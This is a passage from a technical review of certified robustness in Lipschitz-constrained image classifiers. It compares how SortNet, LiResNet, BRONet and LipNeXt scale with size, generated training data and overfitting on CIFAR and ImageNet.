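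A unit that takes the maximum over all its inputs avoids the problem. Units in the l-infinity distance network compute ‖x − w‖∞ + b, and two layers of them can represent every Boolean function. Zhang and colleagues generalise this in SortNet, whose units sort all their inputs before taking a weighted sum. On MNIST at an l-infinity radius of 0.3, SortNet certified 93.40% of test images, while a MaxMin network's certified accuracy was trivial. On CIFAR-10, SortNet certified 56.94% at 2/255 and 40.39% at 8/255.

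SortNet's certificates use only a global Lipschitz constant. The other methods in these tests use local information, bounding each unit's values over the ball around a particular image, but they typically certified three to six percentage points fewer images on CIFAR-10.

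## How accuracy grows with the size of Lipschitz-constrained networks

Until about 2023, larger Lipschitz-constrained networks barely did better than smaller ones, although they should have if small size were what limited their accuracy. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists an orthogonal network with 18 million parameters that certified 64.3% of CIFAR-10 test images at an l2 radius of 36/255, which is also the radius for the results below unless the text gives another. A CPL network with 236 million parameters certified 64.4%. On CIFAR-100, the larger network certified 33.4% and the smaller one 35.2%. On Tiny-ImageNet, an SLL network with 1.1 billion parameters certified 23.2%, while BRONet certified 29.0% with 75 million.

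In the LipNeXt paper, Hu and colleagues describe most earlier systems as small, plain stacks of convolutions that had at most 32 million parameters and underfitted even CIFAR-100. Some groups had tried deeper and larger designs, but the gains soon levelled off.

### Why extra layers did not help

In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) trained three kinds of network at three depths, all with 256 channels and the same loss. The table shows certified accuracy.

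| Blocks | CIFAR-10, plain | CIFAR-10, ResNet | CIFAR-10, LiResNet | CIFAR-100, plain | CIFAR-100, ResNet | CIFAR-100, LiResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.0% | 60.3% | 65.5% | 36.5% | 33.5% | 37.2% |
| 12 | 59.2% | 60.0% | 66.3% | 35.0% | 33.5% | 37.8% |
| 18 | no convergence | 60.1% | 66.6% | no convergence | 33.6% | 38.0% |

The plain network lost almost five points on CIFAR-10 when its depth doubled, even though the deeper network had enough capacity to match the shallower one. MaxMin leaves pairs that are already sorted unchanged, so the deeper network could have copied the shallower one by using identity matrices in its extra layers, but training did not find a function that good.

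The conventional ResNet trained at every depth but did not improve as it got deeper, probably because the bound for its residual blocks is loose. LiResNet uses a linear branch, x + Conv(x), and applies the activation after the sum. This makes the block a single convolution whose kernel is the learned kernel plus an identity kernel, so power iteration can estimate the block's norm directly. Since a plain convolution could represent the same block, LiResNet's lead over the plain network also comes from easier training.

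Even for LiResNet, an increase from 5 million to 49 million parameters raised certified accuracy only from 64.4% to 66.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 36.3% to 38.3% on CIFAR-100. Adding images from a diffusion model to the larger network's training set raised accuracy further, to 70.1% and 41.5%, a bigger gain than the nearly tenfold increase in size gave.

LiResNet also produced the first deterministic certificates on ImageNet, with 45.6% clean and 35.0% certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues give its size as 86 million parameters, but the LipNeXt paper lists 51 million. Running certification on all 50,000 validation images took less than a minute.

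### Gains that did not come from size

BRONet shows how much accuracy can change while the number of parameters stays about the same. On ImageNet, Lai and colleagues began with a LiResNet of 98 million parameters that certified 35.3%, and changed one thing at a time:

- Their logit annealing loss raised certified accuracy to 36.6%.
- Replacing a learned downsampling layer with l2 pooling, which preserves the norm, raised it to 37.1%.
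- Replacing the convolutions with their orthogonal layers raised it to 37.6%.

The final network had 86 million parameters, fewer than the starting network. Enlarging BRONet itself from 37 million to 68 million parameters raised certified accuracy from 69.7% to 70.6% on CIFAR-10, but only from 40.1% to 40.2% on CIFAR-100.

They also put seven kinds of convolutional layer into the LiResNet architecture, with the same loss and generated images. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%, although memory limits restricted one version to two backbone layers while others had twelve. The SLL version reached 76.8% with 83 million parameters, whereas SLL had reached 64.8% in its original architecture with 236 million parameters and no generated images. Comparing published networks by parameter count therefore mostly compares their architectures, losses and training data, so measuring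 the effect of size requires networks that differ only in size.

### LipNeXt on 400 ImageNet classes

The LipNeXt experiments come closest to this. Hu and colleagues trained networks of different widths and depths on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and certified them at the much larger radius of 1. Each LipNeXt block has two square weight matrices with one row and one column per channel, so

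parameters ≈ 2 × depth × width²

With 32 layers, this gives 67 million for 1,024 channels and 1.07 billion for 4,096 channels. Doubling the width quadruples the size, while doubling the depth doubles it. The table pairs wide and deep networks of roughly equal size.

| Parameters | Width at depth 32 | Certified at radius 1 | Depth at width 2,048 | Certified at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 million | 1,024 | 22.9% | 8 | 22.4% |
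| 134 million | 1,456 | 24.5% | 16 | 24.7% |
| 268 million | 2,048 | 26.2% | 32 | 26.2% |
| 537 million | 2,896 | 28.2% | 64 | 26.9% |
| 1.07 billion | 4,096 | 30.0% | 128 | 26.8% |

Widening the network added 7.1 points over four doublings of its size, with successive gains of 1.6, 1.7, 2.0 and 1.8 points and no sign of slowing. Clean accuracy rose from 40.5% to 51.7%. Depth helped about as much as width up to 32 layers, but going from 32 to 64 layers added only 0.7 points, and going from 64 to 128 added none.

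That last result is uncertain. In another comparison, Hu and colleagues held the size at 1 billion parameters and varied the shape of the network:

| Depth | Width | Clean | Certified at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8,192 | 49.5% | 28.6% |
| 16 | 5,792 | 50.4% | 29.2% |
| 32 | 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| 64 | 2,896 | 51.2% | 29.6% |
| 128 | 2,048 | 50.1% | 28.9% |

The network with 128 layers and 2,048 channels appears in both comparisons, but its certified accuracy is 26.8% in one and 28.9% in the other. Hu and colleagues do not explain the difference. If 28.9% is right, going from 64 to 128 layers added two points, and accuracy was still rising with depth. Of the five depths, 32 layers did best, but its 0.4-point lead over 64 layers is much smaller than the 2.1-point gap between the two results for the same network. The network's shape seems to matter less than its size, since certified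 accuracy varied by only 1.4 points across a sixteenfold range of depths.

### LipNeXt on all of ImageNet

For the full dataset, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two radii, each with a maximum training radius 1.5 times the test radius. LiResNet++ in the table is a 2024 successor to LiResNet by Hu, Leino and colleagues. Lai and colleagues attribute its gains mainly to generated images and architectural changes.

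| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LiResNet++ | 83 million | yes | 49.0% | 38.3% | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
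| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

When neither model is trained with generated images, the largest LipNeXt has a certified accuracy 3.6 percentage points higher than BRONet's at a radius of 36/255. Adding two million generated images brings BRONet within half a point of that LipNeXt, though BRONet is only about one twenty-third of its size. LipNeXt would probably gain from generated images too, but Hu and colleagues did not use them on ImageNet.

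At radius 1, LipNeXt is well ahead of LiResNet, but the larger radius lowers clean accuracy from 57.0% to 41.0%. At this radius, the 2-billion-parameter network certifies only slightly more than half of the images it classifies correctly. With the 1-billion-parameter design, certified accuracy at radius 1 fell from 30.0% on 400 classes to 21.1% on all 1,000.

These appear to be the highest deterministic results on ImageNet so far. The tutorial by Brau and colleagues, which discusses LipNeXt, cites no later results. The earlier caveat about certificates in 16-bit arithmetic applies to LipNeXt's figures.

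The adversarially trained ImageNet networks described earlier all faced l-infinity attacks, mostly at 4/255, so their robust accuracy cannot be compared with these figures. An l2 certificate at radius 1 implies an l-infinity guarantee of only 0.66/255 for a 224 × 224 image, which has 150,528 values. Randomised smoothing can be compared at the same norm and radius, and in 2023 Hu and colleagues acknowledged that it had certified more ImageNet images than LiResNet. However, smoothing's guarantees can fail in about 0.1% of cases, and each one takes around 100,000 extra runs of the network.

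### Gain per doubling

The next table compares networks of different sizes within the same family, trained with the same method on the same data. The last column gives the average gain in certified accuracy per doubling of the parameter count.

| Network | Training data | Radius | Parameters | Certified accuracy | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 5 → 49 million | 64.4% → 66.9% | 0.8 |
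| LiResNet | CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 5 → 49 million | 36.3% → 38.3% | 0.6 |
| BRONet | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 37 → 68 million | 69.7% → 70.6% | 1.0 |
| BRONet | CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 37 → 68 million | 40.1% → 40.2% | 0.1 |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 64 → 256 million | 71.2% → 73.2% | 1.0 |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 64 → 256 million | 41.3% → 44.1% | 1.4 |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 and generated images | 36/255 | 256 → 512 million | 79.2% → 81.7% | 2.5 |
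| LipNeXt | CIFAR-100 and generated images | 36/255 | 256 → 512 million | 51.2% → 55.2% | 4.0 |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet, 400 classes | 1 | 67 million → 1.07 billion | 22.9% → 30.0% | 1.8 |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | 36/255 | 1 → 2 billion | 40.3% → 41.2% | 0.9 |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | 1 | 1 → 2 billion | 21.1% → 22.4% | 1.3 |

Most doublings in network size add between half a point and two points. LipNeXt keeps improving at sizes where earlier designs had stopped, but each additional point takes a large increase in computation. The two largest gains involve generated images, which suggests that a larger network needs more data to benefit from its size. But each of these gains comes from a single step without repeated runs, and the CIFAR-100 result looks odd because certified accuracy rose by 4.0 points at 36/255 but only 0.7 points at 72/255, while clean accuracy rose by 1.5 points.

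### Larger networks overfit small datasets

On CIFAR-10, quadrupling LipNeXt to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy at 36/255 but lowered it at larger radii, from 59.2% to 58.8% at 72/255 and from 45.9% to 43.3% at 108/255. Clean accuracy rose from 81.5% to 85.0%. When Hu and colleagues enlarged the network further, clean accuracy kept rising while certified accuracy fell. They attribute this to robust overfitting, in which a network becomes more robust on its training images but less so on new ones.

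Generated images largely removed the problem. The 256-million-parameter network's accuracy rose from 73.2% to 79.2% at a radius of 36/255 and from 43.3% to 54.9% at 108/255. With these images, the 512-million-parameter network did better than the smaller one at all three radii.

Prach and Lampert measured the effect of data by training 1-Lipschitz networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10, with more epochs for smaller subsets so that every run took the same amount of computation. Each doubling of the data added about five points, several times what doubling the parameters adds in the table above. Training longer on the same images helped much less, and accuracy levelled off.

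On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 together, the curve is S-shaped. It is almost flat while the network is close to guessing, then rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of images, and flattens again near 100%. One of their explanations for the logarithm is that only a few training images, such as the nearest ones, determine the answer for a given test image. The n-th image added then has a chance of about 1/n of being one of them. Going from n to 2n images adds up these chances to

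1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(2n) ≈ 0.69

which is the same for every large n. They present this as an intuition and not a proof.

Generated images help less per doubling than this rate suggests. BRONet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 70.6% to 78.3% when Lai and colleagues added 4 million generated images to the original 50,000, a gain of about 1.2 points for each of more than six doublings. Prach and Lampert also saw diminishing returns when they added up to a million generated images without enlarging the network. They suggest that the lower quality of generated images may explain part of this.

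The generated images may also carry information from outside CIFAR-10. Prach and Lampert report that Hu, Leino and colleagues filtered their generated images with a model trained on 940 million images. Brau and colleagues call generated data effective but doubt that it can be scaled indefinitely.

### Whether capacity is the bottleneck

Lai and colleagues attribute the difficulty of training Lipschitz networks to limited capacity, and support this with a theorem. For a network with Lipschitz constant L, the average margin loss on the training set is at least

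prediction error − 2R − (a term that shrinks with more data)

where R measures how well the class of networks can fit random labels. They bound R by L/τ times the average length of an input, where τ is the margin beyond which the loss is zero. A small L keeps R small and therefore the loss high.

With realistic numbers, however, the bound is uninformative. A CIFAR image with values around 0.5 has an l2 norm of about 28, so for L = 1 and τ = 1 the theorem guarantees only that the loss is above about −56, and this loss is never negative. Still, a 1-Lipschitz network cannot enlarge every margin without limit, because the distances between images prevent it.

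To test whether 1-Lipschitz networks can fit their training data, Prach and Lampert tried to make them overfit. They trained a convolutional network and an 8-layer fully connected one on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 epochs, without data augmentation and with a loss that encourages large margins. The fully connected network certified almost all training images, even at radius 1, but its accuracy on test images was much lower at every radius. They conclude that capacity "is not the current bottleneck", although they expect larger networks to help once the training set grows by a few orders of magnitude.

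This finding and the reports of underfitting can both be true. Certifying nearly every training image took thousands of epochs without augmentation, and a network trained with an ordinary recipe may certify far fewer. The test used CIFAR-10, while the underfitting was reported on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, which has far more images and classes, networks of this size may be too small. The steady gains from widening LipNeXt are consistent with that, but Hu and colleagues report no training accuracy, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better fit rather than better generalisation.

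The constraint on the layers doesn't prevent high clean accuracy. Prach and Lampert trained one 1-Lipschitz architecture with a loss that has an adjustable trade-off. It reached 93.2% clean accuracy with no certified accuracy at one setting, and 76.8% clean accuracy with 61.7% certified accuracy at another. Changing the loss therefore shifted clean accuracy by 16 points with the same number of parameters.

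Larger networks or more data may not fix some of the remaining errors on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues point out that the dataset contains mislabelled images and photographs with several objects, for which a single robust label makes little sense.

### Comparison with the law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke estimate that a robust ImageNet model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, which is 5 to 50 times as many as the largest LipNeXt has. If each further doubling in size added 0.9 points, as the last one did, certified accuracy at 36/255 would be about 43% at 10 billion parameters and 46% at 100 billion, which is still far from solving ImageNet.

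Neither LipNeXt's results nor this extrapolation tests the law, which concerns models whose training error is below the noise level in the labels. LipNeXt's figures are accuracies on new images, which don't show whether the network memorised wrong labels. The law also sets only a minimum size, and every network in the ImageNet table above is larger than the lowest of the earlier ImageNet estimates, 48 million parameters.

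Prach and Lampert's overfitting experiment is closer to what the law describes, because it measures a smooth fit to the training set. Scaling the formula's 154 million parameters for CIFAR-10 down to radius 1 gives about 29 million. Their fully connected network had roughly 70 million weights, which is consistent with the law. But the law's constants are unknown, and Prach and Lampert did not look for the smallest network that could achieve the same fit.
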